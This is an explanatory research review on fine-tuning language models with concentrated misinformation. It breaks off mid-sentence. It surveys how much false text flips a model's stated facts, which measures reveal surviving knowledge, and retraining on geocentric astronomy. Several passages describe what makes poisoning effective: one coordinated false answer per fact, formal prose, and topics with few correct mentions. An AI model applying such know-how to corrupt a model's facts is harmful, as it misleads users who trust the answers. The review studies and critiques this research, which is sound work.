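# How fine-tuning on concentrated misinformation changes the facts a language model states, and what survives inside it

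## What it means for a model to hold, lose or replace a fact

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns many facts. For example, a good model answers 79 when asked for gold's atomic number.

Further training can undo this. Suppose developers train a finished model on a *contrary corpus*, meaning text that repeatedly contradicts what the model learned earlier. After enough of this training, the model may answer 78. This can happen without an attack, because companies update their models on newly collected text. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) points out that such text inevitably mixes verified facts with speculation, error and coordinated misinformation.

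What happens inside the model is harder to establish. The old fact may be gone, or it may remain in the model even though the answer has changed. Experimenters have reported both, and some of the disagreement arises because they use the same word for different measurements.

### Weights, layers and hidden states

A model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its computations, to make that token slightly more probable. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true, so it treats a sentence that gives gold's atomic number as 78 the same way as one that gives the correct number, 79.

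The computation runs through a stack of *layers*, often a few dozen. At each token position, a layer takes in a long list of numbers, called the *hidden state*, changes it and passes it on. After the last layer, the *output layer* converts the hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, called a *logit*, and a standard function (softmax) turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Hidden states exist only while the model processes a particular text, so a learned fact has to be stored in the weights, which persist between prompts. Researchers mostly look for the fact in the hidden states that those weights produce.

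*Pre-training* is the first long round of training. *Fine-tuning* is any further training of a pretrained model, whether on documents or on question-answer pairs. *Continual pre-training* is fine-tuning that continues next-token training on new documents. Many experimenters save computation with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. Deleting the addition restores the old model exactly. We can't infer from this that the model with the addition still holds the old fact, because $W + BA$ can behave quite differently from $W$.

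### A fact as a key and a value

Researchers often write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (gold, atomic number, 79). *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) treats recalling such a fact as a lookup in an *associative memory*. The subject and relation together form the key, the object is the value, and the model's weights map the key to the value.

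In the simplest version a single matrix does all the work. Each key is a vector $k$ of length one, and the memory returns the value $v = Wk$. To move the answer for this key toward a new value $v'$, training adds

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(v' - v)\,k^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The same matrix also serves every other fact. For a fact with key $q$, the output changes by $\eta\,(k \cdot q)(v' - v)$, which is close to zero if the two keys have nothing in common and substantial if they resemble each other. Questions about the atomic numbers of gold and silver have the same form, so their keys probably overlap, and a false claim about gold may drag silver's answer along with it. A real model spreads recall over many layers, so this is only a sketch, but it does show why changing one fact can disturb others.

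This problem was severe in early neural networks. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts the experiments of McCloskey and Cohen (1989), which gave *catastrophic forgetting* its name. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it answered them all correctly, and then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. The share of correct answers on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% after ten, and to zero by trial 15. McCloskey and Cohen attributed the forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets such networks generalise.

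Learning the twos does not contradict the ones. An older experiment on people is a closer parallel to a contrary corpus. Barnes and Underwood taught subjects to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (*dax* with *regal*), then to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. The subjects lost the first list gradually. McCloskey and Cohen also trained a network on a task closer to this design, and it again lost the old pairings abruptly.

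Early on, Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently lost. Relearning was often very quick, which suggests that the weights had kept something that the outputs no longer showed. According to French, later work found that not all catastrophic forgetting is this shallow.

### Measuring which answer a model favours

Churina and colleagues measure a change of fact by setting two answers to the same prompt against each other. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y^{+}$ the true answer and $y^{-}$ the false one. The *answer preference* is

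$$\Delta = \log p(y^{+} \mid x) - \log p(y^{-} \mid x)$$

where the log-probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A positive value means the model favours the truth over the falsehood, and a negative value means the reverse. One of their pairs is the atomic number of gold, 79 (true) against 78 (false). The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic, which uses natural logarithms.

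| State of the model | p(79) | p(78) | Answer preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.03 | +3.0 |
| After training on the false claim | 0.10 | 0.50 | −1.6 |
| Unsure of both | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

The preference falls by 4.6 from the first row to the second, so the odds of the true answer against the false one shrink by a factor of 100. The preference depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.006 and 0.0003 would also give +3.0, although a model with those values would nearly always write something else. It therefore helps that Churina and colleagues also sort the generated answers into correct, poisoned (the false version) and ambiguous (neither).

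A single pair of answers is also a narrow test. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs each correct answer with each plausible incorrect one and defines knowledge of a fact as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, averaged over different wordings of the question. If 79 is compared with nine wrong numbers and training has lifted only 78 above it, the answer preference for the trained pair is negative, but the score on this definition is still 8/9 because the damage is confined to one wrong answer.

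Answers of different length are harder to compare. Summing the log-probabilities of all their tokens does not make them comparable, although Churina and colleagues write that it does. Each token's log-probability is at most zero, so extra tokens can never raise an answer's total. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) note this in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) contains the same warning, that the raw sum may frequently default to the shortest option. The usual remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens, but this can change which answer scores higher.

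In an invented example, a model asked for the capital of France gives Paris, a single token, a probability of 0.30. Marseille is two tokens, the first with probability 0.40 and the second with probability 0.60 given the first, so the whole word has a probability of 0.24. The summed log-probabilities are −1.20 for Paris and −1.43 for Marseille, so the answer preference is +0.22 and the model counts as correct. When the log-probabilities are averaged per token, Marseille rises to −0.71 while Paris stays the same, so the preference becomes −0.49 and the same model counts as having adopted the falsehood.

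The summed log-probability measures how likely the model is to produce exactly that string, but it penalises longer answers. The average removes that penalty but favours words whose later tokens are almost fully predictable from the first. Qian and colleagues also consider dividing the sum by the number of characters, and subtracting the log-probability that the answer has without the question, which corrects for words that are common anywhere. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025), a study of grammar, takes the more cautious approach of analysing verbs such as *admires*, which is two tokens while *admire* is one, separately from verbs whose two forms are one token each. For work on contrary facts, it is safest to compare two answers with the same number of tokens. If that isn't possible, the change in the model's preference between the two answers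 over training is more trustworthy than which answer it prefers at any one point, because the token counts stay fixed.

### Reading the inside of a model

Three instruments recur in this research, and each has a characteristic weakness.

The *logit lens* applies the output layer directly to a middle layer's hidden state, skipping the remaining layers, to show which answer that state favours. At each layer, Churina and colleagues subtract the logit of the false answer's first token from that of the true answer's first token. They report that, for the few multi-token answers in their set, this difference agrees with the model's preference between the full answers. The measure could still fail for gold's atomic number, because some tokenisers split numbers into digits. 79 and 78 then start with the same token, so the difference is zero whatever the weights contain. A weak reading in a middle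 layer is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form that the output layer can't decode until later layers transform it.

*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another and observes the change in output. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, swapped in single hidden states from a run on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, and measured how far the output moved toward "TRUE". To study contrary training, Churina and colleagues copy a state from a clean model into the retrained one, and count a fact as rescued if its answer preference rises from below zero to zero or above. A rescue helps locate where the two models differ. It is weaker evidence that the retrained model still holds the fact, since the copied state may have supplied it.

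A *truth probe* is a linear classifier trained on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. The simplest version from Marks and Tegmark subtracts the average hidden state of false statements ($\mu^{-}$) from that of true statements ($\mu^{+}$) to get a truth direction, $\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$. It then scores a new statement with hidden state $h$ by $\sigma(\theta^{\top} h)$, where $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1.

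Such a probe may detect something that usually accompanies truth rather than truth itself. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists coherence and likelihood as possible confounds. Marks and Tegmark guarded against the likelihood confound by including negated sentences, for which probable text tends to be false. In one set of negated translations, truth and log-probability correlated at −0.89. The problem is more serious after contrary training, which aims to make a false sentence probable. A probe that tracked likelihood would then indicate that a fact had been replaced when the model had only become more likely to produce a phrase.

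Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, turn probe scores into a measure of what is left of a fact after training. They subtract the mean score of statements of the false version from that of statements of the true version, and divide by the standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts:

$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

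Papers define "belief" differently, so a model could believe a fact by one definition and not by another. In this formula, belief is a margin on a probe. For Churina and colleagues, it is the answer preference. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model believes a fact if it behaves as though it believes it, and a model that attributes the fact to its prompt fails the test.

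### Four things that "overwritten" can mean

Suppose a model used to answer 79 and no longer does. At least four different states of affairs fit that description.

A model may state a false answer while the true one can still be recovered from it. For example, it writes 78, but a truth probe still scores the statement about 79 above the one about 78, or the model prefers 79 when it has to choose from a list. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found such a split, with false answers to open questions but multiple-choice probabilities that still favoured the true ones. Detecting this requires comparing the stated answer with another reading of the same model. A gap between the two means little unless we know how wide it was before training, because ordinary models show one too. Gekhman and colleagues tested three models that had undergone no contrary training and found that a classifier on hidden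 states ranked answers better than any score based on output probabilities, by an average of 40% in relative terms (from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma).

The truth may also still be in the weights and recoverable, even though the usual readings miss it. Researchers call this spurious forgetting. A test for it must recover the fact without supplying the answer. If somebody retrains the model on gold's atomic number and it then answers 79, they may only have taught it the fact again, unless it relearns much faster than a model that never knew it. But if 79 comes back after brief training on other old facts, or after removing a displacement that many facts share, the weights must have held it all along.

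The false claim may also have replaced the true one. Surviving belief would then be near zero or below, the model would answer 78 under any wording and draw conclusions from it, and recovery tests would fail. Replacement is the hardest of the four to establish, because a method that finds no trace of the truth may be unable to detect it.

Lastly, the model may come to assign a low probability to both answers. The probability of 79 falls without a matching rise for 78, and the outputs scatter over other numbers. An answer preference near zero does not identify this state by itself, since the preference is zero whether both answers have a probability of 0.45 or 0.02. Telling these cases apart requires the total probability of the two answers or the share of ambiguous outputs. Averages over many facts can also hide differences, since a mean preference of zero may come from a hundred undecided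 facts or from fifty intact ones and fifty that have flipped.

### Three things that "internal structure" can mean

Claims that a model's internal structure survived training are similarly ambiguous. Sometimes they refer to general language ability, which researchers test with benchmarks. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found only modest losses on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Such a result rules out severe general damage, but it provides almost no evidence about the model's knowledge of gold. Churina and colleagues trained their models on 52 items, and a general exam could easily miss the loss of all of them.

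Sometimes it means the *geometry of hidden states*, meaning which inputs produce similar states and which don't. A common index for this is CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares the pattern of similarities across a set of inputs in two models. Churina and colleagues found that CKA stayed high overall, and took this as a sign that the change was local. But CKA subtracts the average state before comparing, so it cannot detect a shift that all the inputs share. This matters because Palit and colleagues describe a case where the model stops recalling old facts even though they keep their positions relative to one another.

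The remaining sense is the *stored fact itself*, and only tests on that fact provide evidence about it: the model's answer preference under several wordings, the probe margin between true and false statements of the fact, and attempts at recovery. These tests also need a *matched truthful control*, a second model trained in the same way on the same text but with true claims in place of the false ones, because any fine-tuning changes hidden states and can disrupt a probe. If the margin for gold shrinks just as much in a model trained on documents that give its atomic number as 79, the false claim that it is 78 did not cause the change.

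## How much false text flips an answer, and which outputs change first

Churina and colleagues (October 2025, revised February 2026) made the most direct attempt to measure how much false text it takes to change a model's answers. They trained finished models on mixtures of true and false statements about the same facts and recorded how the answers changed during training. The results show roughly how the effect varies with the amount of false text and the order in which outputs change, but the training corpus was very unusual.

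### Fifty-two facts, each with one false rival

Many of the facts come from the General Knowledge Norms, a set of trivia questions that psychologists have also used to study the *illusory truth effect*, people's tendency to believe a claim more after hearing it repeatedly. Churina and colleagues added items from mathematics, chemistry and translation. They used GPT-5 to generate a plausible wrong answer to each question and checked the answers by hand. In these answers, the fastest animal is the tiger instead of the cheetah, hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck, and the capital of France is Marseille.

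They then wrote out each pair many times, in the style of social media, encyclopaedias, news, forums and academic prose, and in several question formats. This gave 147,884 items about 212 entities. The training runs covered only 52 of the entities because computing power was limited.

The four models came from the open Qwen2.5 family and had 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each run used a poison ratio, the share of false items, of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0, and any remaining items stated the true version. A run lasted about 12,000 steps, with four sequences of up to 256 tokens per step.

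### The dose curve

| Poison ratio | False answers, as a share of all answers | False items per fact (estimate) | True items per fact (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5–9% | 90 | 830 |
| 0.5 | 27–33% | 460 | 460 |
| 0.9 | above 55% | 830 | 90 |
| 1.0 | above 55% | 920 | 0 |

The ranges cover the model sizes, and the highest value, about 64%, is for the 7B model. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the batch settings, assuming that each sequence held one item and that the items were spread evenly over the 52 facts.

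At every ratio, roughly 25–35% of answers were ambiguous, matching neither version. More false text therefore mostly turned correct answers into false ones and did not noticeably increase the share of ambiguous answers.

The paper's abstract overstates this result. It describes poisoning of "50–100%" as moderate and claims that it flips over 55% of responses. That is true at poisoning ratios of 0.9 and 1.0, but at 0.5 the figure was 27–33%, and correct answers were still at least about as common as false ones. An earlier workshop abstract from the same project made a stronger claim, that flips occur with minimal exposure. The figures for a ratio of 0.1 don't support that if "minimal" refers to the share of false text.

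If we leave out ambiguous answers, a model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give false answers 10% of the time at a ratio of 0.1, 50% at 0.5 and 100% at 1.0. The 3B model at 0.1 gave 64% correct and 8% false answers, so 11% of its unambiguous answers were false. At 0.5, the midpoints of the reported ranges give about 43%, and the same calculation gives roughly 80–90% at 0.9 and 1.0. The real models were fairly close to copying frequencies, and differed most clearly at 1.0, where they still gave some true answers.

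This comparison is crude, because a copier that always wrote its single most probable answer would jump from no false answers to all false answers as the ratio passed 0.5. But it does raise the question of whether next-token training favours the truth at all when both versions are equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on models that had no earlier knowledge to defend. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then calculated the share of probability that went to the correct solution:

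$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

The sum runs over every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced, so a model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50%. When one consistent false rule generated all the errors of a given type, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size from 3.5 to 86 million parameters. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the share at 86 million parameters was 59.0%, a modest preference for the truth. One other single false rule was an exception and lost ground to the correct answer.

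The number of different falsehoods matters more than these figures suggest. Suppose half of all statements about gold give 79, and the other half are divided evenly among ten wrong numbers. A model that copies these frequencies gives 79 a probability of 0.5 and each wrong number 0.05, so 79 remains by far the most likely answer although half the text is false. Krestnikov produced this effect deliberately by using two false rules instead of one. This raised the fraction of pairs in which the correct solution beat a wrong one from 47% to 79%, while the correct solution's share of the total probability stayed at about 48%. Churina and colleagues gave each fact a single false rival, which is the most effective way to use a fixed amount of false text. Their curve therefore fits a coordinated falsehood better than it fits scattered errors.

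### Counting statements instead of shares

The table also shows that a count of false statements can mislead. At a ratio of 0.1, about 90 false items per fact left more than 90% of the answers unpoisoned. Under full poisoning, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 steps, when each fact had received only about 77 false items. The difference most likely arose because the true statements in the mixture kept reinforcing the correct answer.

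In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) did count the statements they used to teach models false capitals. Every statement they added about a target country named the wrong city. With 500 such statements per fact, the 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen2.5 models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, where a case is one country in one training run. With 1,000 statements, both favoured the false capital every time, and six other models favoured it between 95.8% and 99.6% of the time. One of those six has 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. The models were choosing between two named answers, so we can't compare these results directly with the share of generated answers in the table, but they suggest that the effect on direct questions isn't confined to very small models.

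The number of false documents needed to flip a fact probably depends on what the documents look like, what else the model is trained on and what counts as belief. The documents' style may matter. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models on conflicting documents. The models learned faster from formal text and from text with fewer spelling mistakes, and favoured the claims in such text when sources conflicted. Larger models showed a stronger preference. The researchers traced the preference to features that signal agreement with the majority of the data, and they could instil a new preference by changing which features went with the majority. A false claim in academic prose might therefore be more likely to change a model's answer than the same claim in a forum post. Churina and colleagues included both styles but report no results by style, so their curve averages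 over any difference between them.

The more serious limit is that their corpus held only statements about the selected facts. A poison ratio of 0.1 therefore means that a tenth of the statements *about these facts* were false, not a tenth of an ordinary training set. In an ordinary update, false statements about the capital of France would be a tiny fraction of the text, mixed with unrelated documents and many correct mentions of Paris. False statements about a rare or recent event may have few correct mentions to compete with. In a test with real Facebook posts about Australian bushfires, Tian and Rizoiu found that a model repeated a misleading arson claim in 15 of 36 answers after training in which the posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. A small share of false text in the whole corpus can thus be enough for a model to repeat a claim when few other documents discuss it.

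### Plateaus and sudden flips

Churina and colleagues report that the models' preferences barely changed for long periods, then shifted rapidly to the false version. This happened at all four model sizes and at both low and high poison ratios. They suggest that false associations stay latent until exposure passes a threshold.

A simpler explanation fits part of this pattern. An answer flips when the model's preference changes sign, so if the preference falls steadily from +3.0 to −1.6, the recorded answer stays correct for most of the way and then changes at once. Tian and Rizoiu saw large shifts in preference on facts that still passed a direct test. The regular checkpoints were also about 1,160 steps apart, so a change that took several hundred steps could look like a jump, although the researchers added extra checkpoints early on and around the first flip. The learning rate fell gradually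 after the first 200 steps, which makes late plateaus more likely whatever the text contains.

Even so, full poisoning changed the 3B model's output quickly. The average gap between the two answers' output scores fell from +0.5 at step 100 to −4.8 at step 1,161 and −7.3 at the end. About two thirds of that fall happened in the first tenth of training.

Churina and colleagues report the first visible shift under full poisoning at roughly 1,000 steps, which they equate with about 100,000 tokens. But their batches of four 256-token sequences give 1,024 token positions per step, so 1,000 steps cover about a million.

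Training programs often pad short sequences to a fixed length with blank tokens, which could explain the difference. If each sequence holds one item, the first 1,000 steps contain 4,000 items, which would total 100,000 tokens of real text at an average of 25 tokens each. Twenty-five tokens is about the length of a short social media post, but it seems too short for an average that includes encyclopaedic and academic passages. According to the paper, the number of steps was also calculated by dividing the tokens in the dataset by 1,024. For a run of 12,000 steps, this implies about 12 million tokens, or a million for every thousand steps, unless the dataset count already included padding. The exposure at the first visible shift was therefore between 100,000 and a million tokens. Either amount is tiny compared with a model's original training, but all of it was about 52 facts.

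Some answers changed much earlier than the average did. At step 100, after about eight false items per fact, the 7B model under full poisoning already gave 25 as the product of 5 and 6.

### Why familiar facts moved further

Churina and colleagues found that concrete, common facts ended with more negative answer preferences, while specialised or time-specific ones stayed comparatively stable, although one might expect the best-known facts to resist the longest.

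Part of the reason may lie in how next-token training works. Suppose both answers are single tokens, so that the answer preference equals the difference between their logits, $z_{\text{true}} - z_{\text{false}}$. If we treat the logits as numbers that training can adjust directly, one step on a sentence with the false answer changes them by

$$\delta z_{\text{false}} = \eta\,(1 - p_{\text{false}}), \qquad \delta z_{\text{true}} = -\eta\,p_{\text{true}}$$

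where $\eta$ is the step size. The step raises the false answer and also lowers every competitor in proportion to its current probability. The answer preference therefore falls by $\eta\,(1 - p_{\text{false}} + p_{\text{true}})$.

For a well-known fact with $p_{\text{true}} = 0.60$ and $p_{\text{false}} = 0.03$, the fall is $1.57\,\eta$. For an obscure fact where both answers have a probability of 0.02, it is $1.00\,\eta$. The first false examples have more effect when the model is confident in the truth, because they have more probability to take away. But the true answer to a well-known fact also starts with a larger lead, so a faster fall doesn't guarantee an earlier flip.

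This advantage disappears as the true answer becomes improbable, so it can't fully explain why familiar facts *ended* further below zero. The false answers may explain the rest. "Tiger" and "ball" are common words that a model can produce easily. A specialised false answer is more likely to be a rare word of several tokens, and each extra token lowers its summed log-probability. It would therefore score lower even if training had displaced the true answer just as thoroughly. The published averages do not separate these explanations.

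### Answers change first, then explanations fall apart

Churina and colleagues also tested whether models could justify their new answers. They gave each checkpoint a question and the false answer it had produced, then asked it to explain the reasoning.

Checkpoints from about the first 300 steps usually produced fluent, false explanations. The 7B model wrote that helium has the atomic number 4 because its nucleus contains four protons. Helium has two protons, and 4 is the mass number of its common isotope. Asked about the supposedly unsinkable ship that sank in 1912, the 3B model answered with the *Lusitania*, but added details that belong to the *Titanic*, writing that the White Star Line had built the ship and that more than 1,500 people had died. The question had mentioned the date and the maiden voyage but not the shipping line or the death toll, so the model seems to have kept much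 of the *Titanic* story and changed the ship's name.

After about 1,000 steps, the false answers persisted but the explanations usually broke down. Near the end of training at a ratio of 0.9, the 3B model still gave Marseille as the capital of France, but followed it with a request for travel tips instead of an explanation. Other checkpoints repeated one sentence until the output ended.

The answer therefore changes first, then the model justifies it coherently, and then the surrounding text degrades while the answer stays false. The boundaries between these stages are loose. The paper's examples of collapse include outputs from the 7B model at step 300, while its examples of coherent justification include one from the 3B model at step 1,131, where the poison ratio was only 0.1. Some runs seem to reach the second stage sooner than others.

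Churina and colleagues take the coherent justifications as evidence that the falsehood had entered the model's knowledge and was not just a surface pattern. That inference is weak because the prompt already contained the false answer, and ordinary models often go along with a false premise. The test needs a comparison in which the original model explains the same false answers. If its explanations were equally fluent, the justifications would mostly reflect compliance, not what training had changed. The researchers evaluated an unpoisoned control run on four benchmarks, but this does not provide that comparison.

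The later collapse is hard to attribute to falsehood. Thousands of short items about 52 facts, many in the voice of a social media user, would probably teach a model to write in that voice even if every item were true. Even at a ratio of 0.1, where nine tenths of the items were correct, the 7B model answered a question about hibernation with a request for winter travel advice and then with fragments of the word "estivation". The researchers suggest that continued training had overwritten the instruction-following that the models learned earlier, and narrow repetition is enough to explain that.

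### The wording and language of the question

Churina and colleagues report that the answer to the hockey question flipped at a poison ratio of 0.1 in four prompt formats: filling in a blank, judging a negated true-or-false statement, returning structured data (JSON), and answering a question that began "As of today". It flipped only at 0.9 in multiple choice, and only at 1.0 for the direct question and its paraphrase. The researchers infer that tightly constrained prompts are the most vulnerable.

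Four formats supposedly flipped at 0.1, but of their printed answers, only the one to the true-or-false prompt mentioned a ball. The answers to the fill-in-the-blank and "As of today" prompts described a small, hard disc, which is a puck. The answer to the JSON prompt was a cheerful remark about being finished. Some formats had also failed before training. The original model's JSON answer was 42, and its multiple-choice answer was a hockey stick, which wasn't one of the options.

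At a low dose, the models often lost the ability to answer in the requested form before they began giving the false answer. A program that scores any departure from "puck" as a flip will count these format failures as changes of belief. The direct question gives the clearest evidence because its answer changed from "puck" to "ball", and only under full poisoning. The model then wrote that it was "obsessed with that little rubber ball", which suggests that it had picked up the style of the training posts along with their content. These results come from one item, so the exact order in which the formats changed may not hold for others.

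Fine-tuning on false text usually makes correct answers rarer and the false version more common, but in one study the second effect depended on the language of the question. Churina and colleagues trained models on English text and asked the same questions in English and in Russian, using translations that a native speaker had made and checked. Correct answers became rarer in both languages. In English the models increasingly gave the false version, while in Russian more of the answers matched neither version.

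The loss of the true answer thus carried over to Russian more than the new false answer did. If training had changed a single record of the fact that the model uses in every language, the false version should have appeared in Russian too. The result fits better with training that weakens the old answer broadly but strengthens the new one mainly for English wordings. Alternatively, 12,000 steps of training on short English items might have made the models' Russian answers worse whatever the items claimed. Separating these explanations would require Russian questions about facts absent from the training text, or a model trained only on true English items.

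### Damage beyond the 52 facts

The unpoisoned control matters most for the benchmarks. Churina and colleagues report a severe loss on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Over the checkpoints of the poisoned runs, the 3B model fell from 0.529 to averages between 0.367 and 0.408, and the 7B model fell from 0.579 to averages between 0.309 and 0.365.

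To find out whether false text had caused this, they trained a 3B model on the same schedule with only true items. They call its decline modest and attribute the rest to poisoning. That conclusion is doubtful, because the control ended about 0.15 to 0.17 below its starting score, while the poisoned 3B runs were 0.17 to 0.18 below theirs at their lowest points. The control declined more gradually, so false text may have sped up the decline, but it seems to have made it only slightly larger. The average decline was also larger at poison ratios of 0.1 and 0.5 than at 0.9 and 1.0, which is the opposite of what we would expect if false statements did the damage.

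The paper's strangest result is that the 7B model improved at formal logic after poisoning. Its score on the logic questions from a collection of hard reasoning tasks rose from 0.472 to averages between 0.733 and 0.814. Churina and colleagues suggest that poisoning reduced interference from the meaning of the words. But the 3B model scored 0.860 before further training, so the 7B baseline looks abnormally low. The 7B model may have lost marks for the form of its answers, and further training may have changed that form. The paper has no 7B control to test this. The poisoned 3B models scored slightly lower than the original 3B model, by amounts within the range of fluctuation in the 3B control.

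Scores hardly changed on two other benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and HH-RLHF, a collection of paired responses in which people preferred one to the other. The stability of HH-RLHF is not very reassuring, because the untrained models scored 0.487 and 0.489. If the score is the share of pairs in which the model favours the better response, they were already no better than chance and had no measured ability to lose. The paper's very small p-values also call for caution, because the tests treat seven or eight checkpoints from one run as independent measurements. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so their agreement is little evidence that a second run would give the same result.

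The safety tests are also ambiguous. Churina and colleagues ran Garak, a program that probes language models for vulnerabilities, and list its "Snowball" test among the results that worsened most. But their appendix reports pass rates, and the 3B model's rate on that test rose from 0.384 to 1.000. If a higher pass rate means the model resisted more attacks, its result improved. Even then, the model might not be any safer, since one that responds to everything with trivia could pass many such tests.

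A stricter comparison confirms that much of the general damage can come from training itself, rather than from the false content. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9B Qwen3.5 model on false capitals and compared it with a matched truthful control. The falsely trained model scored 4.39 percentage points below the original model on MMLU, a broad exam, but only 0.31 points below the control, a difference that chance could easily produce. For a false claim about the spleen, the gaps were about 8.0 and 0.2 points. In two other model families, truthful training made the models fail most decisions that required them to write A or B, although they still answered every direct question about the facts correctly.

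## Training on a whole contrary body of science: geocentric astronomy and climate denial

Geocentric astronomy contradicts far more of modern science than a false capital or atomic number, which is wrong about only one fact. Astronomers before Copernicus placed the Earth at rest in the centre of the universe and explained the motions of the planets with a working theory of spheres and circles. Anyone who knows the theory can often predict what its supporters would write about a new question, which isn't possible with a list of unrelated errors.

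This kind of predictability seems to help a falsehood. In another experiment on mathematical problems, with models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, Krestnikov varied how he chose the wrong answers in the corpus. When the models could learn the pattern behind the choice, the correct answer's share of the probability fell from 55% to 43%, compared with the 50% expected from copying. The correct answer was still more probable than the specific wrong answer that fit the pattern. But Krestnikov trained all his models from scratch. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, used historical astronomy to study both a model that had never learned the modern account and one that had.

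### A small model raised on old books

For the first phase, De Bernardis trained a 110-million-parameter model from scratch on 2,851 documents from Project Gutenberg. He left out science books and deleted passages that mentioned Copernicus, Galileo or the Earth's orbit. He then further trained a copy of the model on a mixture of 80% pre-Copernican astronomy and 20% general text. The astronomy included Ptolemy's *Almagest*, Aristotle's *De Caelo* and Sacrobosco's medieval textbook on the sphere. Both models completed each of 112 unfinished sentences 15 times, and another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the completions.

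Training on geocentric books reduced the share of geocentric outputs from 3.3% to 1.9%. Mentions of a moving Earth also fell, from 8.3% to 5.7%. Ambiguous outputs, which discuss astronomy without taking a clear position, rose from 41.0% to 54.8%. Hedging phrases such as "it would seem" appeared in 20.2% of outputs, up from 11.6%. De Bernardis concludes that the model had mainly picked up the hedged style of scholastic prose.

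These outputs are weak evidence about the model's cosmology, since the judging model rated about 94% of them as only partly coherent. The judge also seems to apply the geocentric label too readily. One output it labelled geocentric discusses Saturn and *epicycles* (small circles whose centres travel along larger ones) without indicating what lies at the centre. The occasional mentions of a moving Earth could come from the training text, because Aristotle and Ptolemy both discuss the idea in order to reject it, and some of those passages may have survived the filter. The mentions therefore don't show that the model recombined other ideas into a new one, as De Bernardis suggests it did.

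Training can't overwrite modern astronomy in a model that never learned it. The same is true of larger historical models such as the one in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which has 7.24 billion parameters and a knowledge cut-off of 1913. Only De Bernardis's second phase tests a model that already knew the accurate science.

### Ptolemy for a model that already knew about orbits

In the second phase, De Bernardis trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same geocentric astronomy. Qwen's original training almost certainly covered modern astronomy, and probably the history of astronomy too. He used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen original weights to 4 bits each. He trained one version for 500 steps (about 4 million tokens) and another for 1,000 (about 8 million). He then gave the original model and both trained versions the same 112 sentences, five times each, for 560 outputs per model.

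He also changed the labels to separate a text's *explanatory frame* from its *stance*. The frame is premodern if the text relies on celestial spheres or epicycles to explain what happens in the sky, and modern if it relies on orbits. The stance is the text's position on the Earth, which may be geocentric, heliocentric (the Earth moves, or the planets circle the Sun) or ambiguous.

The two can come apart. After 1,000 steps, the model completed a sentence about the Sun's yearly path through the zodiac by attributing it to "the motion of the earth", in the prose of an old treatise. The judging model labelled this output premodern and heliocentric. (The passage is still confused, because it goes on to describe the Earth's rotation on its axis, which causes day and night.)

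| Share of outputs | Original model | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geocentric stance | 8.2% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| Heliocentric stance | 21.4% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Premodern frame | 30.9% | 64.5% | 65.4% |
| Geocentric, among premodern outputs | 24.3% | 22.7% | 23.5% |
| Heliocentric, among premodern outputs | 12.7% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Heliocentric, among modern outputs | 68.7% | 71.0% | 66.7% |

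The paper gives two values for the original model's premodern share, 35.2% and 30.9%. The table uses 30.9% because it matches the average of the results for the four prompt types.

Most of the change happened in the first 500 steps. The premodern share roughly doubled and heliocentric outputs became rare, but the geocentric share rose less than half as much as the heliocentric share fell.

### Splitting the change into frame and stance

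De Bernardis argues that training changed how often the model entered the premodern frame, and had little effect on how often it took a geocentric stance once there. To show this, he writes the probability of a geocentric output as a sum over frames:

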